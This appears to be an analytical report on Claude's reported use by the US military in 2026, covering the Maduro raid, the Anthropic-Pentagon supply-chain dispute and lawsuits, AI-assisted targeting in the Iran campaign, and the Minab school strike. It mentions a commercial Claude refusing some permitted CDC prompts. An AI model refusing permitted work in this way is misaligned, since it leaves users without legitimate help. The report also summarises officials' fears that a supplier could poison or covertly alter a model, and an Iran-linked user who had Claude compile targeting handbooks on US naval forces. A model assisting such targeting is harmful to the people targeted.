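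At a hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* on 30 July, a government lawyer, James Harlow, said the executive's question was about an "ongoing" operation, according to the live notes in Parloff (2026). That description does not fit the raid well, since the raid was over before dawn. Harlow may have meant the wider US campaign around Venezuela, which included a naval blockade of oil tankers. When Lin asked what the question had been, Harlow said it was not suitable for the public record. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, accepted the government's version only for the sake of argument. The case made it more credible that the military used Claude, but it did not reveal the task.

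### Whether the use broke Anthropic's policy

Several early reports compared the raid with Anthropic's public usage policy. Méndez and Babu summarised the policy as forbidding the use of Claude to support violence, design weapons or carry out surveillance, and SAN added that it restricts "battlefield management applications". Any use of Claude in a bombing raid and an armed abduction would probably have breached those rules, unless the task was very remote from the fighting.

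The military was working under different rules from civilian users. Anthropic's complaint describes a government addendum that lets agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence they have lawfully collected, which the civilian policy would not allow. Anthropic also makes Claude Gov, a version for national security customers that is less likely to refuse requests involving classified documents or military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the terms in force in January 2026 also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, had applied throughout.

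Nothing reported about the raid falls under either prohibition. Maduro is not an American, and no account describes a weapon that chose its own targets. Even if Claude had suggested sites to bomb, the ban on lethal autonomous warfare would probably not have applied as long as a person made the decision. Neither prohibition addresses the dispute over whether the raid violated international law.

Both sides have also said there was no breach. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its policy "in all cases", and Michael made the same point for the Pentagon in his memo. Each had reasons to say so, since Anthropic was trying to keep a customer and Michael wanted to show that the company's question had been unreasonable. Still, opponents in a bitter lawsuit rarely agree on a point like this, so their agreement is some evidence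 that there was no breach.

Two doubts remain. Lin's order gives examples of what the military's terms allowed, not the whole policy. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its other restrictions in talks that began in autumn 2025, which suggests that some were still in force on the night of the raid. One of them could have applied to an unreported use of Claude in the raid.

The other doubt is about how Anthropic would know whether the military had complied with its policy. The court found that the company's policy for the military is purely contractual. Anthropic cannot enforce it technically, read the military's prompts or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Even in its complaint, the company wrote that the Pentagon was "reportedly" using Claude in its most important missions. Its confidence that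 the military had complied presumably rested on what Palantir or the Pentagon had told it.

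## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon after the raid

Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it could learn about the model's part in the raid only by asking. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what the company said to Palantir. Eight weeks after the raid, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The company and the Pentagon had been arguing since the autumn before the raid about what the military could do with Claude.

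### The conversation with Palantir

The Pentagon's version first came from an unnamed senior administration official, who told Axios in mid-February that an Anthropic executive had contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official thought the question implied disapproval, "because obviously there was kinetic fire during that raid, people were shot". A Pentagon official, also unnamed, told Fox News that the question had "alarmed" the Palantir executive, who reported it to the Pentagon.

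An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Because of that exception, the denial does not rule out a question to Palantir. Amodei made a similar exception on 24 February, when Hegseth put the claim to him in person. According to Axios, Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised concerns, or had even mentioned the subject to Palantir beyond normal working conversations.

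Both sides therefore seem to accept that someone at Anthropic said something to Palantir about an operation. They disagree about what it meant, and nobody has published the words. The Pentagon's version passed from one executive to another, then to the Pentagon, and then to officials who spoke anonymously. It also became harsher. In the February version, the executive had asked whether the military used Claude. In his memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" and its "propriety". Judge Lin, in her August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, noted that the Pentagon's records do not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, the legality or morality of the operation, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

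There was an innocent reason to ask whether Anthropic's technology was used in the raid. That morning, Trump said that the lights of Caracas had gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (Rinehart, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that such remarks gave anyone at the company good reason to wonder. The question could still have worried the Pentagon if it thought Anthropic might act on the answer.

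### What Michael feared

Besides fearing an outage in the next operation, Michael said in his March podcast interview that "some guardrail" might cause a refusal and that a rogue developer could "poison the model" so that it invented facts or ignored instructions, Ma reported. He wrote in his memo that Anthropic itself could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed its "redlines".

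The evidence in court undermined the last of these fears. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. An installed model does not change by itself, so to update Claude, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before approving. By the summer, government lawyers had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could shut down Claude during an operation.

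A refusal by the model is more plausible. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked on the problem. Claude Gov is less likely to refuse, but no test can cover every request an officer might make in a crisis. Such a refusal would come from the model's training, though, and not from what Anthropic's executives thought of a particular raid.

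The remaining concern is that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). This is a serious point, but it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

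Michael immediately looked for other suppliers. He contacted OpenAI, and the Pentagon also brought in xAI. "I want all of them," he said on the podcast, because "I need redundancy". A second model is a sensible precaution in case the first fails or refuses, but it is not a reason to ban the first. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026), citing the Guardian and ProPublica, noted that Michael had held stock in xAI. This doesn't show that he acted for personal gain, but it is another reason not to rely on his account alone.

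### From contract talks to exclusion

Anthropic and the Pentagon began arguing over usage terms in autumn 2025, while discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a standard officials also call "all lawful purposes". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

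According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". An officer would understandably not want to call a software company during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage restrictions.

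On 9 January, six days after the raid, Hegseth issued a memo ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. In one of its headings, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He made his remark about models that "won't allow you to fight wars" in a speech on 12 January, and news reports connected it with the Anthropic talks.

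The emails between Amodei and Michael, made public through the lawsuits, show how little either side moved. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he was "hoping that we are closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei restated his limits. In an email on 15 January, he wrote that Anthropic had based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave and was "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected Amodei's distinction between defensive and offensive weapons.

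News reports had outlined both sides' positions since January. In mid-February, Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, told Fox News that the department was reviewing its relationship with Anthropic and that its partners must "be willing to help our warfighters in any fight".

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later gave the court an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to compel companies to supply what national defence requires.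 Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on the Thursday, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that access. Trump announced his ban at 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, more than an hour before the deadline. A little over an hour after Trump's announcement, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The government later conceded that no law allowed that wider ban. Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, so the military could keep using Claude during the war in Iran.

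OpenAI announced its own classified agreement that evening. Amodei called the agreement's safeguards "safety theater" in a staff memo that soon leaked.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael sent Amodei a message about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, he had written that the company was an "unacceptable national security threat". It is hard to believe he meant both statements literally. He may have seen the designation partly as a way to pressure Anthropic, though this is not stated in any document.

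### Who decides how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's case is mainly about democratic accountability. Voters choose the president and Congress, Congress makes the law, and the military operates within it. If a company can forbid a lawful operation, its unelected executives have some control over how the country fights. The official who spoke to Axios also said there was a large grey area around both limits and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use separately. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses", because commanders then cannot be sure what the product will do.

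Parnell added that the Pentagon had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's conditions would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. Officials still objected to them because of the grey areas and on the principle that a supplier should not set the limits.

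Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but he argued that a supplier may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic, which had trained and tested Claude, believed the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon could buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

He also told Michael that US law permits some domestic surveillance and was not written with AI in mind. A promise to stay within the law would therefore leave room for surveillance on a scale that Congress had never considered. This concern is reasonable, but it is a judgement about the law, and the Pentagon can fairly reply that Congress should make that judgement. Anthropic has a better claim to expertise on autonomous weapons, where the question is what Claude can reliably do.

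The two sides' principles are compatible to the extent that the Pentagon can insist on its terms, Anthropic can refuse them, and the two can part ways. Rinehart thinks the government had the right to set the limits of lawful military use but not to retaliate against a company that refused the deal. He also notes that Hegseth's memo allowed 180 days to put the new language into contracts, but the designation came after 53 days.

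The Pentagon answered that ending its own contract would not have removed Claude, because contractors such as Palantir build the model into their products. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem.

### Two lawsuits

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so on 9 March the company went to two courts.

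| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation and the bans by Trump and Hegseth | 8 April: leaves the designation in force for the time being |
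| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

No appeals court reversed the March injunction, although The Next Web reported that one had. The government appealed against the injunction to the Ninth Circuit without asking for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal. The April ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), was about the other designation. The judges declined to suspend that designation while they considered the case, and they did not decide whether it was lawful.

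The Iran war counted in the government's favour. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". Trump had ordered the ceasefire the day before. The judges also mentioned a recent disagreement about uses of Claude in military operations, probably the Palantir episode.

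In August, Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage and did not cover a company that openly insisted on contract terms. In her view, the government had not explained why one employee's question, with no further action, suggested that Anthropic would poison its own models.

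The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law more broadly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary on an AI news site. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the definition of a supply-chain risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. On this reading, the definition does not require a bad motive, so it hardly matters whether the question to Palantir was hostile.

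Both judges had shown some sympathy for the government's position at the May hearing, where Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law's reference to manipulating a product meant deliberate, deceptive subversion and did not cover a contractor that was "honest and upfront" about its restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label, a warning that applies to every company on the May list, whatever its contract says.

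The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older, narrower law, so the two decisions can both stand. Lin's decision set aside the designation made under that law, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when there is no evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials filed a brief in support, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, both former national security advisers (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The officials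 called the security rationale a pretext, because the Pentagon had announced the penalty before producing its formal justification.

The request was still undecided in the second half of November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

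### How far the raid caused the break

The raid cannot have started the quarrel, because the Pentagon had already demanded in the autumn that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions. Michael's complaint about an "approval role" also goes back to a meeting a month before US forces entered Caracas. Hegseth's memo came soon after the raid, but it extended the Pentagon's existing demand on Anthropic to all suppliers.

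The emails support the same conclusion. None of the passages that Lin or The Next Web quotes mentions the raid or Palantir. The closest is an exchange about press "noise", in which Amodei complained about public statements by "senior administration officials". He may have meant the Axios story, whose source had that title. Lin found no discussion in the record of Anthropic being untrustworthy until after the dispute became public. Michael later said that the Palantir question had shocked the Pentagon's leaders, but he seems to have kept it out of his correspondence with Amodei. The omission is only moderate evidence, because the operation was sensitive and he could have had good reasons not to mention it.

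Some evidence also suggests that the raid made things worse. Hegseth raised the Palantir claim with Amodei on 24 February, and unnamed officials told Fox News that the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were not central to the dispute. But when Michael had to justify the designation in writing, he put Anthropic's contract terms first, followed by the supposed approval role and the company's statements to the press. He listed the question about the operation last, saying it had "further compounded" a hostile posture. The courts also found other causes. Lin blamed the government's anger at public criticism, and the D.C. Circuit majority blamed Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term.

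The government's lawyers later told Lin that the Pentagon feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed. She took that to mean that accepting the terms would not have saved Anthropic. If distrust mattered more than the terms, the raid had a larger role, because the Palantir conversation was one of the few incidents the government could cite. But officials' actions at the time suggest that the terms mattered more. Hegseth had offered Anthropic a way out if it accepted them, and Michael was still trying to finish a contract after the designation.

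Even without the raid, Anthropic would therefore probably have lost its place on the classified networks unless one side had given way on the two limits. The raid more likely alarmed officials about their dependence on one supplier, sped up their search for others, and perhaps made them more willing to treat a contract dispute as a threat to national security.

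## The use of AI in the air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Claude was still running on the military's classified networks, and reporters soon wrote that staff had used it in the campaign, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury.

### What officials confirmed

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign as head of US Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that "advanced AI tools" helped his staff sift through vast amounts of data and could turn processes that had taken "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". He added that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and when. He did not identify any of the systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. At a Pentagon briefing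 on 16 April, he said he had met teams who used AI "every single day" and that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

Two other statements connect AI more closely with targeting. Hegseth told senators on 30 April that AI gave the military an advantage in areas including "targeting cycles" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, ABC News). The same month Michael Kurilla, the general who led Central Command before Cooper, said the command had built a system that could "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours", meaning that it could attack targets that came up during the fighting as well as planned ones. He said Cooper was using "that same system today against Iran" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, CNN). Kurilla had retired by then, and he was describing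 what the system could do, not what it did on a particular day.

Cooper confirmed that his command used AI in the war and that it saved time, but he did not say which tasks became faster. The "processes" could include searching satellite images, matching a weapon to a target or drafting orders, and AI could have greatly sped up one of these without speeding up the others. Cooper's assurance about human decisions covers only the final step, and he did not say how long an officer spends on it.

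No official quoted in these accounts said that Claude was one of the tools. The official evidence for Maven is better, because Mazol linked the growth in its users to the war. Klare writes that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose the weapons, but the official he quotes about Maven, Stanley, describes the software in general and does not mention Iran. Introducing a podcast on the subject, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment said "the government won't tell you" which AI systems the military was using or what they did.

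### The number of targets

US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and had passed 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more than 3,000 in roughly the first week, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*. Cooper said on 11 March that the number was more than 5,500. On 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000. That total included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, according to Klare. The 13,000 figure does not cover the whole war, which Trump was escalating again by July, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Final Letter to DoD re Access to Care after Port Shuaiba Strike* (2026).

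These figures imply that the pace fell from 1,000 targets on the first day to about 410 a day over the next 11 days, and then to about 290 a day until the ceasefire. Planners had the most time to prepare for the first day, which was also the busiest. Representative Ansari's office wrote in a letter that "weeks, if not months" of intelligence gathering and target planning preceded the campaign. Central Command had been compiling its list of Iranian targets for decades.

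A high strike count does not show how many targets AI proposed. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes a planning sequence in which intelligence staff first build a database of thousands of possible targets. AI could speed up that stage or any later one for an air base that an analyst had identified 20 years earlier. A strike on that base would count towards the total the same as a strike on a launcher that software had spotted that morning. The total also leaves out any targets that AI proposed and officers rejected.

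*The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (Brennan Center, 2026) comes closest to giving a number for the targets AI proposed. It refers to reports that AI had generated "hundreds of recommendations for targets". It dates from 12 March, when US forces had already struck more than 5,500 targets. If the reports were right, AI had proposed only a minority of the targets by then, though the number may have risen later. On the day of Cooper's video, Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target", but US forces went on to strike about 7,500 more targets in less than four weeks. Staff may have found many of those during the war, and AI is most likely to have made a difference with new targets, but this is an inference.

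Comparisons with earlier wars don't settle the matter either. In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen call the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Cooper described the opening of the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the "shock and awe" attack on Iraq in 2003. If both comparisons measure the same thing, the military managed about half as much without Maven in 2003, rather than a tenth. But they may measure different things, such as how many targets a staff can process and how large the attack was. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range, which software does not change.

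### What AI reportedly did

In an early report on 1 March, Reuters cited one source who said the Pentagon had used Claude in the attack, but the agency could not determine how (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Iran*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal was more specific, reporting that Central Command had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (quoted in Olson's 2026 Bloomberg column, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*).

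The Washington Post relied on three people familiar with Maven and mostly described Maven and Claude as a single system. The News published the opening of the Post's story as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), and the Ukrainian website Hvylya relayed more of it. NBC News had two sources on Palantir's systems, according to an Independent article on Newswav. Some accounts name no system, including a news story excerpted by GigaLaw as *AI Tools Playing Important Role in U.S., Israeli Attacks on Iran* and an article from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, first published in Foreign Policy as *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026).

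| Reported function | Source | System named |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing targets | Washington Post, in Hvylya | Maven with Claude |
| | Wall Street Journal, in Olson | Claude |
| | CNN, in Lyngaas | "AI tools like" Claude |
| | NBC News, in Newswav | Palantir's systems |
| Locating targets | Washington Post, in Hvylya | Maven with Claude |
| | Brennan Center | Neither |
| Ranking targets | Washington Post, in Hvylya | Maven with Claude |
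| | Foreign Policy | Neither |
| Choosing weapons | Klare | Maven |
| | GigaLaw | Neither |
| Assessing legality | Brennan Center | Neither |
| Simulating scenarios | Wall Street Journal, in Olson | Claude |
| | Brennan Center | Claude |

The accounts disagree most about whether Claude itself proposed targets. Lyngaas, citing multiple sources familiar with US operations, reports that tools such as Claude sifted data to flag potential targets. Defense One, again drawing on Joshi, argues that Claude helps coordinate Maven's other components rather than recommending targets directly. It calls Claude an "add-on", partly because the components that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model. But Bloomberg's sources described Claude as central to Maven, according to Responsible Statecraft.

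Some of this disagreement may be about words. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image-recognition software. Mande and Allen quote this from Manson's book on Maven. Batir left the government in 2025, so he was describing what the models could do, not how they were used in Iran. Suppose an analyst asked Claude which of 3,000 vehicle detections looked like a missile unit on the move, and it returned six. One source might call that identifying targets, while another might call it a convenient way to search other programs' results. Claude probably did contribute to some of the proposals, but none of these accounts links it to a particular strike.

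Less evidence supports the reports about locating and ranking targets. The Post's sources apparently said that the combined system issued precise coordinates and ranked targets by strategic importance. Coordinates normally come from imagery and other sensor data, which suggests that Maven's older components supplied them. It is less clear which component ranked the targets, because either ordinary software or a language model could do that.

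The claim about weapons is the easiest to believe, since Maven can recommend them without a language model.

The claim that AI assessed legality has the weakest support. The Brennan Center writes only that the Pentagon was "reportedly" using AI to "evaluate whether the targeting is legal". That could mean checking a site against the no-strike list or summarising the relevant rules for a lawyer. It could also mean judging whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive, which is much more serious because it requires moral and legal judgement.

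There is better evidence that Claude was used to simulate scenarios, but it is unclear when. Olson says the tasks the Journal listed were done "during the strikes". The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation that cites the same newspaper, says they were done in the lead-up to the attack. If the Soufan Center is right, at least some of this work took place before Trump's order.

### Why Claude stayed in use after the ban

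Using Claude on 28 February did not break the order, because the government had allowed agencies up to six months to replace Anthropic's tools. GigaLaw's *Hours After Trump's Ban, U.S. Uses Anthropic Tools for Iran Attack* reports that Trump launched the attack with the help of those tools "within hours" of the ban. A Pentagon memo dated 6 March then gave senior leaders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, according to WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*. That period ended on 2 September, but the Pentagon later planned to finish moving its classified work by October, which suggests that the job took longer than the memo allowed.

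The delay was partly technical. Palantir's software can work with several companies' models, and its commercial customers choose from a catalogue, but there was no such choice on the classified networks. Mande and Allen write that Claude had supplied all of Maven's language-model functions until then. Michael said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting a model to classified systems takes much more work than putting software on a public cloud. He said he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily". Two of the Post's sources said that the military would keep using Claude until it could phase in a replacement.

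It is harder to tell how much the military would have lost without Claude. Two of the Post's sources said that most parts of the military used Claude with Maven every day. But if Defense One is right that Claude is an add-on, Maven could still have detected objects, combined data and passed strike requests up the chain of command without it. Staff would have lost a quick way to search and summarise, which would have been a serious inconvenience in the first week of a war but probably would not have stopped the bombing.

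The government's decision to keep Claude also suggests that officials saw little short-term danger in the risk they claimed Anthropic posed. If they had expected sabotage soon, leaving the model inside the main targeting software during a war would have been reckless. They could reasonably reply that removing it suddenly would have been more dangerous than keeping it for a few months, but that reply still implies that they considered the immediate risk fairly low.

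### The case for speed

The military mainly argues that a faster force can strike before the enemy moves, hides or fires. A crew can drive a mobile missile launcher away soon after firing it, so an accurate report that arrives three hours late may be useless. Klare adds that quickly choosing new targets kept Iran from rebuilding what it had lost. One of the Post's sources said Maven and Claude had turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations".

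On 10 March General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent since the war began. These figures are consistent with the argument for speed, but they do not show how much of the decline was due to AI and how much to the thousands of bombs dropped. Iran may also have been saving missiles for later.

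Faster data gathering could also improve judgement by giving analysts more time to question what they find. Cukor, Maven's founding director, said in March that before such software analysts spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson's book. Allen, who helped write the Pentagon's AI policy, told ABC News that a modern system can "almost write the first draft of the intelligence report" for an analyst to review. The benefit depends on whether commanders let staff spend the saved time on checking or use it to strike more targets.

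### The concerns by May 2026

Critics doubted that human review could keep up with AI targeting. Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies military lawyers, told the Guardian that AI was recommending targets "much quicker in some ways than the speed of thought", as Fortune (2026) reported. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, worried that approval could become "a mere formality". Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told CNN that the choice was how fast to "run with scissors" and that the current approach was to sprint.

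These warnings about how speed can affect people's judgement are not based on observing officers in this campaign. The strike on a school in Minab on the first day made them more urgent, although it was unclear whether AI played any part. Members of Congress also doubted that enough people remained to do the checking. Jacobs, Ansari and Crow (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 12 March that budget cuts had left Central Command without resources it needed to deal with civilian casualties.

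Joshi raised a different objection, according to Defense One. He saw "operational excellence" in the campaign but no "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the war's aims. Even perfect targeting software would not solve that problem, because choosing the aims is the job of political leaders. A rapidly growing count of destroyed targets can still make a campaign look more successful than it is.

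### Questions from Congress

In early March the leaders of the House Armed Services Committee said they did not know how the military was using AI in Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. Its Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, said he lacked "that kind of fidelity" to know whether a person always approved the strikes, and added, "My plate is full already." Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted classified briefings. Rob Wittman, another Republican on the committee, was confident that a human always decided. Cooper's video a few days later supported Wittman but gave the committee little new information to check his claim.

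In the letter of 12 March, House Democrats asked what role AI had in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence, and making legal determinations", whether people reviewed its work, and at what point. More than 120 of them signed it, according to Common Dreams, and they requested a reply by 20 March. The timing of the review matters because checking a target before it goes on the list can catch different mistakes from checking it just before the strike.

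Some members of Congress wanted legislation. Senator Mark Kelly told defence officials at a hearing in early March that Congress had not set "any kind of clear statutory framework" for AI in lethal operations. In mid-March Senator Elissa Slotkin announced a bill to require human involvement in launching autonomous weapons and to ban the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance. Her proposals were close to the conditions over which Anthropic had lost its contract.

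At the hearing on 30 April, the day before the Pentagon announced its agreements, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Hegseth she had not yet heard him promise that AI would not make "final targeting determinations". Hegseth told the committee that humans make the decisions, as Cooper had said in March and Trump had told Time magazine earlier in April. Officials disclosed much less about the work that precedes those decisions, in which Maven and Claude were reportedly used.

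### An Iran-linked user of Claude

Claude was reportedly used for targeting both by the US military and against it. On 10 September Anthropic disclosed that an "Iran-nexus threat actor" had used Claude to develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces in the region. According to the company's account, quoted in Schuler (2026), *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, the user built software with Claude's help to collect public information and track ships, and assembled the results into "targeting handbooks". The handbooks listed names of US personnel taken from captions on military photographs, the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast, and websites that revealed naval movements. The user also had Claude compile research on known security flaws in shipboard equipment, including satellite terminals.

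Anthropic banned the account and shared its findings with government authorities. It did not identify the user or the ships. According to IANS's *Iran-linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026), it was unclear whether Iran had used the material in any military operation. The case is one of many in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026.

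Anthropic is the only source for the case, and it has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. Still, its account is more specific than anything officials have published about Claude's work for Central Command. Much of the information was already public, so Claude mainly saved labour in collecting and organising it, much as Cooper said AI did for his own staff. Anthropic could investigate this user because the activity took place on its own service, but it could not monitor activity on the military's classified networks in the same way.

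## The strike on a school in Minab and the question of AI's part in it

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The strike soon became the main example in arguments about AI in targeting, although for months there was no public evidence that AI was involved.

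Walls separated the school from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. The school was less than 100 yards from the base's perimeter, according to NPR (2026). Airwars (2026), an organisation that documents civilian deaths in air strikes, has reconstructed the morning's events from Iranian and foreign reports. Boys had their classrooms on the ground floor and girls upstairs. When staff heard that the war had begun, they closed the school and phoned parents, many of whom had 30 minutes or less to get there. A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, though according to some reports there were three. Staff had taken some of the children to the prayer room because they thought it was safer, and a missile hit that room.

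Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile that no other country in the war is known to have. According to the Polish broadcaster Polskie Radio, a New York Times analysis showed that missiles also hit at least six other buildings on the base. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, told the newspaper that the strikes were "perfectly precise" and that misidentification was the most likely explanation. If he is right, the missiles hit what the military aimed at, and the mistake was in how the school became a target.

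President Trump said on 7 March that the strike was "done by Iran" but offered no evidence, according to ProPublica. Two days earlier, Reuters had reported that US military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible.

### Why the death tolls differ

| Source | When | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's education ministry | 1 March | 149 students |
| Iranian state media | Early March | 165, then 168 |
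| Minab's prosecutor | 9 April | 156 |
| Iranian officials, cited by Reuters | 19 May | More than 175 |
| Iranian state media, cited by CNN | July | 168 children and 14 adults |
| UN fact-finding mission | September | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars | October | 157 to 168 |

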